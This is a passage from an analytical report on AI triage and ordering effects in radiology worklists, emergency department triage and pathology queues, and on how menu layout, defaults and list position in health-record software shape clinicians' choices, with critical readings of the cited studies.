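The method depends on the assumption that a queue that tempts radiologists to read out of order affects their speed only by leading them to do so. This is doubtful for similar scans, because Ibanez and colleagues found that radiologists read faster when chance grouped similar scans together. That speedup would hide some of the time lost by reading out of order, though, so the true loss is probably no smaller than the estimate. In the online appendix, Ibanez and colleagues also show that the results hold when they allow for differences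 between hospitals and when they measure experience by the number of scans read.

Radiologists did better reading similar scans in a row when the scans were already grouped, but did worse when they had to group them themselves. The repetition is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from searching for and choosing the scans. A worklist program could remove that work by grouping similar scans in advance.

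The researchers calculated that following the order would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profits by 3%, the trade site Health Imaging reported. Across 2.4 million readings, the time saved averages about four seconds per reading if the data cover one year and 11 seconds if they cover three, which is too little for a patient to notice.

Another reason to choose a particular order is to reduce the average wait. Reading short scans first can do this even if it slows the radiologist a little. If one waiting scan takes two minutes to read and another takes ten, the waits before reading starts are zero and two minutes with the short one first, and zero and ten with the long one first. But the long scan may be the urgent one, such as a CT of someone with multiple injuries, and a rule based on reading time would keep putting shorter scans ahead of it.

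The estimate also covers only the cases where radiologists read out of order because of what was in the queue. It leaves out reasonable departures such as skipping ahead because a surgeon is on the phone, which also lose a few seconds. The results also come from a setting without AI triage. Experienced radiologists may follow an AI ranking more closely than they followed these queues, because passing over a scan marked as a possible hemorrhage is harder to justify than passing over one that arrived later. But they may also reorder the AI ranking if they think they can improve on it.

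### Pay and the choice of scans

In many departments, radiologists share one list, and whoever opens a scan reads it. This gives them a reason to skip tedious scans, since a colleague may read them instead. A radiologist with a private queue would normally have to read a skipped scan later.

Pay can strengthen the temptation to read out of order. Suppose a practice credits one point for an X-ray that takes two minutes and four points for a CT that takes 12. An hour of X-rays earns 30 points and an hour of CTs earns 20, so a radiologist paid by the point earns more by leaving the CTs to others. Radiologists call this cherry-picking. Intelerad's *Workflow Best Practices Guide* (2024) describes a related habit, "reverse cherry picking", in which radiologists ignore certain scans because they have learned that if they wait long enough, they won't have to read them.

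Intelerad, which sells worklist software, describes this without data, so its account isn't evidence of how often it happens. The findings of Ibanez's team don't settle the matter either. The radiologists they studied favored quick scans, as someone paid by the scan might, but doing so made them less productive, so it was a poor way to earn more if that was their motive. A preference for finishing easy tasks first would explain the same behavior.

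AI flags could make the incentive worse. A practice usually gets the same payment for a head CT whether or not it shows blood, but a serious finding takes longer to describe and often requires a phone call to the treating doctor. In the Chicago data, trainees spent about twice as long on scans with an embolism as on their other reading. For a radiologist paid by the scan, a flag is therefore a sign that the scan will take longer. Most would presumably open it anyway, because they know how dangerous a hemorrhage can be. The temptation to put off a flagged scan is stronger for the less alarming findings that newer tools also flag.

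Intelerad recommends sorting each radiologist's work by the group's priorities and rewarding radiologists fairly for what they complete. A department can also remove the choice of what to read by assigning scans directly. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* describes a new workflow at Changi General Hospital in Singapore that did this, so radiologists could not leave scans that take longer to read for their colleagues. Direct assignment gives the software's order more influence, which also makes its mistakes harder to avoid.

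### What it means to defer to the queue

Reading scans in the order listed is often sensible. Jha argued in HealthExec that radiologists can't tell how important a scan is before they open it. If so, they can't improve on the order by thinking about it, and they lose time by trying. Following the list also protects patients with long, unrewarding scans that radiologists would rather leave to somebody else.

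Radiologists might follow an order of arrival, an AI ranking or a random shuffle equally faithfully, because in each case they read whichever scan is at the top of the list. High compliance is therefore not evidence that they trust the software. Following the list is convenient if the ranking is good, but if the ranking is bad, the radiologists' behavior will not reveal it.

Departures from the list are also hard to interpret. Radiologists may read a case out of order in response to a worried surgeon, read a run of knee X-rays together, or leave a difficult CT for the next shift. Only the first is a clinical judgment, so a count of how often radiologists override the list does not prove that humans are in control.

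The worklist's records could help show why radiologists skip flagged scans. If they skip scans they judge to be false alarms, most of the skipped scans should turn out to be normal. If they skip scans for convenience, the skipped scans should be those that take longest to read, including many of the real hemorrhages. The waits in the study that Aidoc posted fit the first pattern, at one hospital and for one finding. The readings that Ibanez and colleagues analyzed look more like the second.

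## AI triage in emergency departments and pathology

AI triage software in emergency departments uses the same information as the triage nurse to suggest how urgent each patient is. Unlike a scan in a radiology worklist, which stays the same until somebody opens it, a patient in the waiting room can get worse or leave before being seen.

### Urgency levels in the waiting room

A nurse asks each arriving patient about their main complaint, measures vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, and assigns an urgency level. Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (such as a cardiac arrest) to 5 (such as a medication refill). According to ACEP Now's *data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023), nurses separate levels 3, 4 and 5 by how many resources they expect the patient to need, and give little weight to the risk of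 a bad outcome.

The triage level affects the patient's place in line and also, as AHRQ's *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department* explains, the kind of room and clinician the patient gets. Many departments send level 4 and 5 patients to a "fast track", a separate area for simple cases, while level 3 patients take the ordinary route and often wait longer. A patient whom the nurse moves down from level 3 to level 4 may therefore get treatment sooner, whereas moving a scan down a worklist can't get it read sooner.

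Patients in an emergency department's fast track sometimes wait longer than those in the main area. At Long Island Jewish Medical Center in New York, level 3 patients waited a median of 76 minutes after triage for a clinician in the fast track, compared with 46 minutes in the main area. Tsige, Nasir and colleagues (2024) report in *Does practice match protocol?* that the hospital sent about 60% of its emergency patients to the fast track.

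Long waits in emergency departments may cause deaths. *Estimating the waiting time of multi-priority emergency patients with downstream blocking* cites an estimate, based on more than 20 million visits, that about 150 fewer people would die in Ontario each year if the average wait were under an hour. Crowded departments may be dangerous for other reasons, so waiting probably doesn't explain all of those deaths. Canada's triage guidelines set a target wait for each urgency level, which is a looser version of the maximum-wait rule in the Hamburg simulation.

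### How the software suggests a level

Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins and Yale have studied in several papers. Its inputs are the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems. From these it estimates the probability of three outcomes:

- critical care, meaning death in the hospital or admission to intensive care
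- emergency surgery within 12 hours of the emergency department's decision about where the patient goes next
- admission to the hospital

If the probability of critical care or surgery is above a set threshold, the tool suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose level 3, 4 or 5. The suggestion appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation. The nurse can accept the suggestion or assign a different level.

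Jeremiah Hinson, one of the tool's developers, says in Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* that most hospitals let nurses move only one level up or down from the tool's suggestion. This limit stops a nurse from making a very large error when the suggestion is good. It would also stop a nurse from fully correcting a large error by the software, because a patient wrongly placed at level 4 could rise only to level 3. Hospitals presumably allow exceptions for someone who is visibly collapsing.

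### Before and after at three departments

R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues evaluated the tool at three emergency departments in the northeastern United States, comparing the six months before each department adopted it with the six months after. The study covered about 175,000 visits. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the paper at length, reports that nurses said whether they agreed with each suggestion and then assigned their own level. Levin's team gives the distribution of levels and the lengths of stay:

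| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 min | 292 min |

If the proportions had stayed the same, about 10,500 fewer of the later visits would have received level 4 or 5. Nurses also recognized a larger share of the patients who went on to need critical care, even though they rated a smaller share of all patients urgent. Unless the mix of patients changed, they were sorting more accurately.

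After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. The news article also mentions much larger reductions: up to 82 minutes in the average time to discharge, and more than two hours in the time before high-acuity patients went to critical care. The two-hour reduction may be partly due to the supply of intensive care beds, since triage can get a sick patient to a doctor sooner but can't free a bed.

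The before-and-after design also allows other explanations. The first department adopted the tool in May 2021, so its "before" period covered a pandemic winter and its "after" period the following summer and fall. The adjustment may not have removed all of that difference.

Levin and colleagues also credit the shorter stays with making room for 9.6% more visits, during a period when revenue rose by $15.4 million. This probably overstates the effect of shorter stays. If a department has the same number of patients at any one time and each stay is 5% shorter, it can treat about 5% more people. The rest of the increase needs another explanation, such as patients returning after the pandemic. Four of the paper's eight authors, including Levin and Hinson, have posts at Danaher or its subsidiary Radiometer, and Danaher has a commercial interest in the tool.

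### When nurses disagree with the software

Taylor's team found that nurses who usually agreed with the AI tool generally did better than the tool would have alone, while nurses who often disagreed with it did worse.

A nurse who accepted every suggestion would score the same as the software. The high-agreement nurses must therefore have improved on that score through the few suggestions they rejected, while the low-agreement nurses' overrides did more harm than good. As Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, the high-agreement nurses may have had better clinical judgment, which would help them recognize when the software was right, so a hospital might not improve its weaker nurses by making them agree more often.

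A study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York found less benefit from human input. Researchers compared a machine-learning model with more than 500 nurses, who predicted at triage whether each patient would need admission, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The model was right for 85.4% of 46,912 visits and the nurses for 81.6%, Epocrates reports, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. But predicting admission is a narrower task than judging urgency. Some patients need a bed but can safely wait an hour for a doctor, while a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes but no admission.

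### Whether patients moved down came to harm

Taylor's study doesn't establish whether patients who received lower urgency levels came to harm. The researchers used hospital deaths and intensive care admissions to judge triage accuracy, but they did not follow patients after the emergency department to see whether better triage improved outcomes. Chest pain became more common among patients with low urgency levels. If one of those patients went home and had a heart attack two days later, the study would not have linked it to the triage level.

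A before-and-after comparison also can't identify which patients given level 4 or 5 would have received level 3 without the software. It shows only that more patients received those levels. To find out, researchers could have nurses record a level before seeing the software's suggestion, then follow every patient whose final level was less urgent than the nurse's first one.

Based on counts from Levin's team, 2.3% of patients in the earlier period and 2.2% in the later one left before the department had decided what to do with them. This is mildly reassuring, though indirect, because more patients would probably have left if many of those moved down had faced much longer waits.

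One randomized trial reports deaths, but its result is hard to believe. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) assigned 18,000 adults in Istanbul to AI-supported triage, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System, the last two both standard five-level scales. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

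With 6,000 patients in each group, an interval that narrow implies that about 370 patients died in the Manchester group and 150 in the AI group, or roughly 6% and 2.5%. In most emergency departments, well under 1% of patients die before they leave. Either these patients were far sicker than usual or something is wrong with the figures, and without an explanation, we can't tell from this trial whether AI triage saves lives.

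### How doctors choose the next patient

The urgency level matters only if doctors act on it. The usual rule is to see the most urgent patient next and, among patients at the same level, the one who arrived first. Sangal, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Disparities in Queue Jumping for Emergency Department Care*, checked this rule against 314,763 visits to two emergency departments from July 2017 to February 2020. Only 53.2% of patients received care in that order. In the queue, 28.8% were passed at least once by someone at the same or a lower level of urgency, and 14.2% were passed by someone less urgent. Even among level 2 patients, about 15% were passed by someone less urgent.

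Patients with Medicaid (US public insurance for people on low incomes) were passed over about 11% more often than patients with private insurance, after adjustment. Black and Hispanic patients were passed over about 5% more often than white patients. Better urgency levels would not correct this, because the researchers compared patients at the same urgency level.

Sangal and colleagues found little measurable harm to patients who lost their place in the queue. These patients had 2% to 3% higher odds of leaving before their care was complete, but they were not significantly more likely to return within 72 hours or, if admitted, to need a higher level of care while they waited for a bed.

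Some of these departures happen without any doctor preferring an easy case. Tsige's team looked at 126 pairs of patients triaged within ten minutes of each other at Long Island Jewish. In 50 pairs, the less urgent patient saw a clinician first. A department with a fast track has two lines, so the patient at the front of the shorter one can be seen before a sicker patient in the other. But fast-track patients at this hospital generally waited longer, so separate lines can't be the whole explanation.

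Doctors seem to favor easier cases when they are busy. In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) analyzed two years of records, covering more than 90,000 visits, from a hospital where emergency doctors chose patients from an on-screen queue. The odds that a doctor would next pick a low-urgency patient rose by 18% for each additional patient already in their care. At that rate, a doctor who picked a low-urgency patient one time in eight when caring for two patients would do so about one time in four when caring for seven.

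KC and colleagues argue that patients arrive at random, so the mix available to a doctor doesn't depend on how busy that doctor is. This is true of arriving patients but less true of those still waiting, because doctors in a busy department take the urgent patients first and the others accumulate. A busy doctor may therefore pick an easy case because few hard ones are left. The researchers adjusted for how full the department was, which should remove part of this effect.

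The finding also doesn't mean that doctors make heart attack patients wait while they treat sprained ankles. Only 18% of the patients counted as easy, so the "difficult" group must have included many with moderate problems. Kenan Institute's *Task Selection and Workload in the ER* describes the research as a study of which non-urgent patients doctors choose.

The 2020 *Management Science* version of *Task Selection and Workload* used six years of data to study doctors who picked easier cases. These doctors appeared to treat more patients per shift, but they completed less work once its complexity was taken into account. They also learned less from easy cases than from hard ones. Radiologists who read their quickest scans first also lost time, though probably because they had to search for them.

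The paper's explanation for the behavior is weaker than its hospital data because it comes from a laboratory experiment run by Francesca Gino, a co-author whose other research has faced allegations of data fabrication, which she denies. In *Task Selection And Workload*, a Many Co-Authors page on the sources of the paper's data, the other three authors state that Gino had no part in collecting the hospital data and that they never had the raw data from the experiment.

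AI could make it easier for busy doctors to pick simple cases, since more accurate urgency levels would help them predict which patients will be quick to treat, but none of these studies tests this.

### Stomach biopsies in Wales

Pathologists examine tissue samples under a microscope or, increasingly, as scanned images. Their queues are much longer than radiology's, and patients wait for weeks. In Wales, hospitals label stomach biopsies "urgent" or "routine" based on the clinical notes and what the doctor saw through the endoscope. A cancer that looked harmless at that point goes into the routine queue.

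Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, ran software from the Israeli company Ibex on 848 consecutive cases from three Welsh health boards between March and June 2025. Several of the researchers work for Ibex. The software flagged all 40 cancers (including high-grade precancerous changes), 34 in the urgent queue and six in the routine one. It also raised 23 false alerts for cancer, so about 63% of its cancer alerts were correct, a high share for triage software.

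Detecting all 40 cancers is a good result, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 91%. For the six routine cancers alone, which triage could help most, it would extend down to about 54%. Pathologists reviewed only cases where the software and the original report disagreed, so the study could not find cancers that both had missed.

The AI results came in after pathologists had finished their reports on these biopsies, so the software did not change the reading order. Aslam and colleagues worked out afterwards which cases the software would have moved forward. They assumed that a flagged case would reach the front of the queue on the day it was scanned, and compared this with a median turnaround of up to 26 working days for routine cases.

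That comparison makes the likely saving look too large. The 26 days run from the taking of the sample to the final report, so they include laboratory work that has to happen before the software has an image to analyze. A more realistic guide is how long urgent cases take in the same laboratories, in median working days:

| Health board | Routine | Urgent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betsi Cadwaladr | 26 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
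| Swansea Bay | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Hywel Dda | 14 | 9 | 5 |

Moving a hidden cancer from the routine queue to the urgent one would therefore save roughly one to two and a half weeks. That is still far more than the 13 hours prioritization saved in the English chest X-ray trial, and it could matter in a country where only 55% to 60% of cancer patients start treatment within the 62-day target. But appointments and further tests could take up some of the time saved, as they did in England.

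The researchers did not estimate how much longer the other patients would wait. The software also looked for precancerous changes, and on the study's counts it would have flagged 185 of the 848 cases (22%) in total. If the laboratory read all of these first, the 40 cancers would be mixed in with 145 other cases. Sorting by severity, which the software allows, would avoid most of this by putting the 63 cancer alerts first.

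A pathologist had signed off one patient's routine biopsy as a benign ulcer, but the software rated it as highly likely to be cancer. The alert prompted the site's clinical lead to look again, order a further stain and confirm an adenocarcinoma. Reading the biopsy earlier would probably have made no difference.

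## Order effects when clinicians choose from a list

A worklist is a queue in which radiologists eventually read every scan, so a low position delays the reading. A doctor who picks one antibiotic from a choice list, such as a drug menu, usually leaves out the others, so a low position could keep the patient from getting the right treatment. Order effects can therefore do more harm in a choice list than in a queue, so evidence from one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

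The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. For an emergency patient who gives up waiting and goes home, a low place in the queue may have the same result as not being chosen.

Hospitals can change a choice list in three ways without adding or removing an option. They can change an option's position by moving it up or down, group several options on one line while others keep a line each, or make an option the default by selecting it in advance, so that the doctor orders it unless they untick it. Studies and news reports often confuse these changes. There is good evidence that defaults change what clinicians order, mixed evidence on grouping, and very little on position alone.

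### Several options on one line

*Nudging Physician Prescription Decisions by Partitioning the Order Set* (Tannenbaum, Doctor and colleagues, 2015) tested the effect of grouping treatment options on the choices of primary care clinicians in the Chicago area. Of the 166 clinicians who were sent a questionnaire, 84 replied. They read seven written cases of acute respiratory infection and chose a treatment for each from a menu.

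In cases where an antibiotic was inappropriate, the menu either listed each over-the-counter medicine separately and grouped the prescription drugs, or did the reverse. In the other cases, where an antibiotic was appropriate, the menu grouped either the broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria, or the narrow-spectrum ones. Doctors try to limit broad-spectrum drugs because heavy use encourages resistance. The researchers randomly chose which version of each menu a clinician saw.

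Here is what two such menus could look like. The drug names are only examples.

| Broad-spectrum drugs grouped | Narrow-spectrum drugs grouped |
|---|---|
| Penicillin V | Azithromycin |
| Amoxicillin | Levofloxacin |
| Broad-spectrum antibiotic (azithromycin or levofloxacin) | Narrow-spectrum antibiotic (penicillin V or amoxicillin) |

The study's two menus offered the same four drugs. Clinicians chose the more aggressive treatments 11.5 percentage points less often when those treatments shared a line (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 20.1). That would be a large effect for a hospital to get from a new layout, but the interval is wide, and the clinicians were answering a questionnaire, not treating patients.

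In the example above, the grouped drugs also come last, so position could explain part of any difference. In later experiments reported in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein asked 299 members of the public online to choose from six-item menus, including a menu of charities that might receive a $10 donation. When the three animal charities had a line each, 85% of people chose one of them, compared with 53% when they shared a line. The average difference across four menus was 36 percentage points, and it was about as large whether the grouped items came first or last. Grouping therefore has an effect that position can't explain, although position may also have an effect of its own.

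One explanation is that people treat the layout as a hint about what others usually choose. If a menu names three animal charities and lumps the rest together, people infer that animal charities are popular. A doctor could reasonably infer the same about treatments listed separately on a menu that a hospital committee had designed around its guidelines. The inference is unreliable when the layout only reflects how somebody happened to set up the software.

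*Effect of two behavioural 'nudging' interventions on management decisions* (Soon, Traeger and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in which 120 Australian family doctors were given four written cases of low back pain, each with three options that followed guidelines and three "low-value" ones that did not. For some doctors, the low-value options shared a single row on the screen, while each guideline option had its own line. The trial found no effect of this layout on how often doctors chose a low-value option (odds ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.64).

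A true effect of three to eight percentage points would fit both studies, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In the Australian trial, doctors who saw the ordinary menu chose a low-value option in 42.5% of cases, and the lower end of the confidence interval would bring that down to about 35%. Spreading options across a row may also affect choices less than putting them under a shared label.

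### Options selected in advance

The clearest result on defaults comes from an order set, a template of related orders that a clinician can place together. In *Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets*, Olson (2015) reports on a transfusion order set that began to include a follow-up platelet count unless the clinician unticked it. The share of platelet transfusions with a follow-up count rose from 7.0% to 59.4%, then fell to 7.5% when the count was no longer selected by default. Few other changes at a hospital would explain both the rise and an equal fall at the moment the setting was reversed. A similar change for red cell transfusions raised the share with a follow-up test from 8.3% to 57.4%.

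The University of Pennsylvania's health system used a default to encourage generic drugs. Its software changed every prescription to the generic equivalent, if there was one, unless the doctor ticked a box labeled "dispense as written". Medical Xpress (2016) reports that generic prescribing immediately rose from 75% to 98%.

*Generic medication prescription rates after health system wide redesign of default options* reports that an earlier change to the drug display at Penn raised generic prescribing by only 5.4 percentage points. The size of the effect evidently depends on how a hospital sets up the default. The earlier change also illustrates the confusion over terms. The Penn researchers describe it as a change in display defaults, while Fierce Healthcare's *Highlighting generic drugs in EHRs boosts generic prescribing, cuts care costs* attributes the gain to "listing generic drugs first",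 which makes it sound like a test of position.

Defaults can also change which tests clinicians order without changing how many. Probst, Shaffer and Chan (2013), in *The effect of defaults in an electronic health record*, asked 72 clinicians at a children's hospital to write admission orders for six fictitious patients. Each clinician used three versions of the order form, for two patients each:

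- With no tests selected in advance, clinicians had to tick everything they wanted.
- With every test selected, they ordered significantly more tests, and each admission cost over $70 more than with either of the other forms.
- With only the tests that pediatric experts recommended selected, they ordered about as many tests as on the blank form, but more of them were recommended ones.

The third version is the best argument for using defaults deliberately. Clinicians seem to have replaced some of their own choices with the experts', which is an improvement if the experts are right.

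Clinicians are probably more likely to override a wrong default when it could cause more harm. In Ansher, Ariely and colleagues' *Better Medicine by Default* (2014), 45 medical residents completed order sets for three case studies. Residents whose options were already selected ordered more unnecessary items, and those who started with nothing selected left out more necessary ones. But these effects seemed limited to less severe errors. The researchers conclude that doctors override wrong defaults when a patient's health is at stake but accept them when the stakes are low.

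This is plausible, and it fits the Pennsylvania result, where accepting the default usually meant giving the patient an equivalent drug. But the evidence that doctors catch dangerous defaults is weaker. Forty-five residents working through three cases may not have made enough serious errors for the study to detect an effect on error rates. They also knew they were being studied, and a tired resident admitting a tenth patient at night might check less carefully.

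*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023), a review, supports the general finding. All nine changes to defaults in its sample improved the intended outcome. None of the studies of these changes had a low risk of bias, and hospitals may be less inclined to publish changes that failed. Even so, an effect as large as Olson's is hard to attribute to weak methods.

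A sorted worklist doesn't have a default in this sense, because no scan opens until the radiologist chooses one. The large effects of defaults are therefore not evidence that moving a scan or a drug to the top of a list would have a similar effect. Software that automatically opened the next scan would be much closer to a default.

### On the screen or off it

An option far enough down a long list disappears from view, which can greatly affect how often clinicians choose it. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Changes to Lab Test Ordering in EHR Could Decrease Overtesting* (2019) describes a liver enzyme test that doctors could order from two lists on the main screen. After the test was removed from both, doctors had to search for it by name, and monthly orders fell from 36,000 to about 1,000. Orders rose to 18,000 a month when the test returned to one of the lists.

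In *Impact of Laboratory Test Use Strategies in a Turkish Hospital*, orders for three tests fell by 44% to 68% after the hospital moved them to the second page of the ordering screen. The hospital made several other changes at about the same time, including banning ready-made test panels, so the drop can't all be attributed to the move. A randomized trial gives firmer evidence. In *The effect of a test ordering software intervention*, Portuguese family doctors ordered fewer unnecessary tests when those tests no longer appeared on a shortcut menu. Adding colored recommendations to the screen made no significant difference.

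The Australian back pain trial also tested this kind of change. Some doctors at first saw only the three recommended options and had to click to see the low-value ones. They chose a low-value option in about 30% of cases, compared with 42.5% for doctors with the ordinary menu. Soon's team says these doctors were "44% less likely" to choose one, but 44% is the reduction in the odds, and the proportion fell by a bit less than a third. The team also calls the design a default, although it selected nothing in advance and instead tested whether doctors would click to see more options.

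Adding suitable options can also change what doctors choose. In a trial with 402 US primary care doctors, the software suggested replacing an opioid prescription or a surgery referral with an anti-inflammatory drug. Doctors who saw one suitable alternative chose it 44% of the time, while those who saw two or more chose one of them 62% of the time, according to Medical Economics' *‘Choice overload’ may not apply to physicians, new study suggests* (2025). Going beyond two made no further difference. The result resembles the grouping effect, in which doctors also chose an approach more often when it took up more lines of the menu. But a second drug also gives doctors an alternative if the first one doesn't suit the patient.

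### The top of the list

The best example of a change in position alone comes from the University of California, San Francisco. Doctors searching for a CT of the abdomen and pelvis saw "CT abdomen" first because the list was alphabetical. Some chose it by mistake, and staff had to correct those orders. The hospital then moved the combined scan to the top by renaming it "CT abdomen /pelvis", with a space before the slash.

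*Behavioral “nudges” in the electronic health record to reduce waste and misuse* (Grouse, Waung and colleagues, 2023) reports that correct orders rose from 4,675 of 5,198 (90%) to 4,955 of 5,192 (95%). Mistaken orders fell by more than half, from 523 to 237. The change took about three hours of staff time.

This was a before-and-after study at one institution, but its timing makes it more convincing than most. The emergency department got the new name four months after the rest of the hospital, and in both places correct orders jumped by four to five percentage points when the name changed. Any other cause would have had to improve ordering at both times. Orders outside the emergency department also kept improving in the following months, which position alone doesn't explain.

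Even so, the study shows only that an option's position in a list can cause slips. The researchers counted an order as wrong only if someone later had to change it to the combined scan, so these doctors presumably wanted the combined scan and clicked on the wrong line. Moving that scan to the top helped them select it. The result doesn't show that a doctor who wanted one drug would choose another because it came first.

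Another example from the same hospital suggests that most doctors look past the first item when they know what they need. Doctors measuring the level of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, usually need the "total" test, but alphabetical order put the slower and more expensive "free" test first. They still chose the total test in 553 of 604 orders (92%). After the hospital redesigned the form, all 149 orders were for the total test. The new form also preselected that test and explained when the free test was appropriate, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of position.

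Emergency doctors at the Cleveland Clinic ordered a plain blood count significantly more often after the clinic listed it first in search results, ahead of a version that also counts the types of white blood cell. They had almost always chosen the more detailed count when it came first, although it costs slightly more and often doesn't affect the decision. Online teaching about the difference, tried before the reordering, had no effect over three months (G2 Intelligence's *New Studies ID Strategies to Address Overuse of Laboratory Testing*). The trade publication doesn't give the size of the increase. The doctors may have had no strong preference between the two counts, and position is likely to matter most in that situation.

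To encourage orders for lactated Ringer's solution, an intensive care unit put it above normal saline in its list of intravenous fluids, because recent trials had linked such solutions to fewer kidney problems. *The Impact of Changes to an Electronic Admission Order Set on Prescribing* (2020) compares the first 100 eligible patients in the three months before the change with the first 100 afterward. Orders for lactated Ringer's from the list fell from 17 to 4.

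Doctors ordered less of both fluids after the change, with saline orders falling from 18 to 9, so the drop in orders for the fluid moved to the top doesn't show that the move discouraged doctors from choosing it. The researchers suggest that the later patients needed less fluid, or that doctors continued whatever the emergency department had started, which was usually saline. Doctors placed only 13 orders for the two fluids combined after the change, too few to tell whether position affected the choice between them.

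On the same day, the unit added a second class of stomach-protecting drug to the order set. Twenty of the next 100 patients received it, and orders for the existing class fell from 45 to 25. Being on the list clearly affected what clinicians ordered in this unit, but the effect of moving up the list was impossible to determine.

A randomized trial in New York aimed to reduce overtreatment of diabetes in people aged 76 and over, partly by using a list with metformin, a common diabetes drug, at the top. *A Behavioral Economics–Electronic Health Record Module to Promote Appropriate Diabetes Management* (Belli, Troxel and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for 66 clinics, half of which would use the new list. Those clinics would also get three kinds of on-screen alert, monthly emails comparing doctors with their colleagues, and a campaign with quizzes based on game shows.

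A pilot at five clinics introduced six changes over about ten months, including a list with metformin at the top. The share of patients whose treatment followed the guideline rose by 5.1%, but the pilot had no control group. Even the full trial can't isolate the effect of putting metformin first, because each clinic gets either all six changes or none. Belli and colleagues say that testing each change separately would take a prohibitively large trial. They also describe the list as a use of defaults, although they mention only that metformin appears at the top and that doctors can still order anything else.

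Position affects some choices in hospitals. When a hospital put the plant-based dish first on its lunch menu, the share of patients choosing it rose by 4.7 percentage points, nearly doubling the odds, according to *Exploring nudging strategies for plant-based dietary choices in hospital patients*. But patients need no training to choose lunch and risk very little by picking the first dish, so doctors choosing a treatment have stronger reasons than they do to read the whole list.

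### Suggestions ranked by software

The effect of position on doctors' choices is harder to test when software ranks the options, because the first item is usually first for a good reason. If doctors mostly choose the top suggestion, they may be responding to its place in the list, or they may have judged it the best option. To separate the two, researchers would have to show some doctors the same suggestions in a different order.

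In *OrderRex clinical user testing*, Kumar, Aikens and colleagues studied a ranked list but did not vary the ranking. Their software learned from past hospital records which clinical orders tend to go together. It showed doctors the ten orders most likely to come next, along with ten others more specific to similar cases. Forty-three doctors each treated five simulated patients, three with the suggestions and two without.

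The doctors used at least one suggestion in 98% of the cases where they had them. They placed about 9% more orders with the suggestions than without (95% confidence interval 1% to 17%), and a panel of clinicians rated both sets of orders about equally appropriate. Since every doctor saw the suggestions in the software's sequence, the trial can't show whether they would have chosen the tenth suggestion more often if it had been listed first.

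The same problem applies to software that lists possible diagnoses. If doctors often agree with the top diagnosis, the software may be accurate, the doctors may trust it, or they may stop reading after the first line. Shuffling the list could endanger patients in a hospital, but researchers can do it safely with written cases.

### The order of clinical information

The order in which doctors receive facts about a patient can also change their conclusions, even when they have no list to choose from. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, sent a written case to 400 randomly selected family doctors and received 315 usable replies. The patient was a young woman with pain on urinating. Her history and physical examination pointed toward a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results pointed away from one. Half the doctors, chosen at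 random, read the laboratory results last, and the others read them first. All estimated the probability of an infection after each piece of information.

Both groups first put the probability at about 68%, based on the patient's complaint alone. By the end, the doctors who read the laboratory results last put it at 51%, and those who read them first put it at 59% (p = 0.03). Each group gave more weight to what it read most recently.

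The order should make no difference if the doctors are combining the evidence correctly. Under Bayes' rule, a doctor converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies the odds by a number for each new finding:

final odds = starting odds × effect of history and examination × effect of laboratory results

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order. A probability of 68% is odds of about 2.1 to 1. The final estimates correspond to odds of about 1.0 and 1.4, so one group treated the evidence as cutting the odds in half, and the other treated the same evidence as cutting them by about a third. (These figures come from group averages, so they describe no individual doctor exactly.)

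The difference of eight percentage points may not have changed anyone's treatment. Both groups considered an infection slightly more likely than not, and many doctors would prescribe an antibiotic at either probability. The effect would matter more for a close decision.

AI triage software also affects the order in which radiologists receive information, since they usually see the flag before the images. If the most recent evidence counts for more, as it did in the bladder infection case, the images should have more influence than the flag. Showing the flag only after a first look at the images could then increase its influence, even though this sounds more cautious. A single written case is a weak basis for predicting how people read CT scans, but a hospital could test the idea by randomly varying when the flag appears.

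## Whether expertise protects clinicians from a wrong machine ranking

A scan's place in an AI-sorted worklist hints at what the software found. When the hint is wrong, automation bias can lead the radiologist to report a false finding or miss a real one.

Experienced clinicians seem to resist false alarms better than beginners do, but they are still quite susceptible to them. It is much less clear that they are better at finding what the software missed, which patients wrongly ranked low depend on. No published experiment appears to have changed only a scan's rank or flag and then compared how well radiologists with different levels of experience detected abnormalities. The evidence comes from experiments in which the software gave a more explicit opinion, and from one large study of a queue in clinical use.

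### Why experts should do better

A specialist who has read thousands of head CTs can form an opinion without the software and recognize a harmless calcified spot that it has mistaken for blood, while a beginner has less knowledge to judge the flag by. The theory of technology dominance also predicts that people with little experience of a task will rely too much on automation, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists. Experts who use the same tool every day may learn where it tends to fail.

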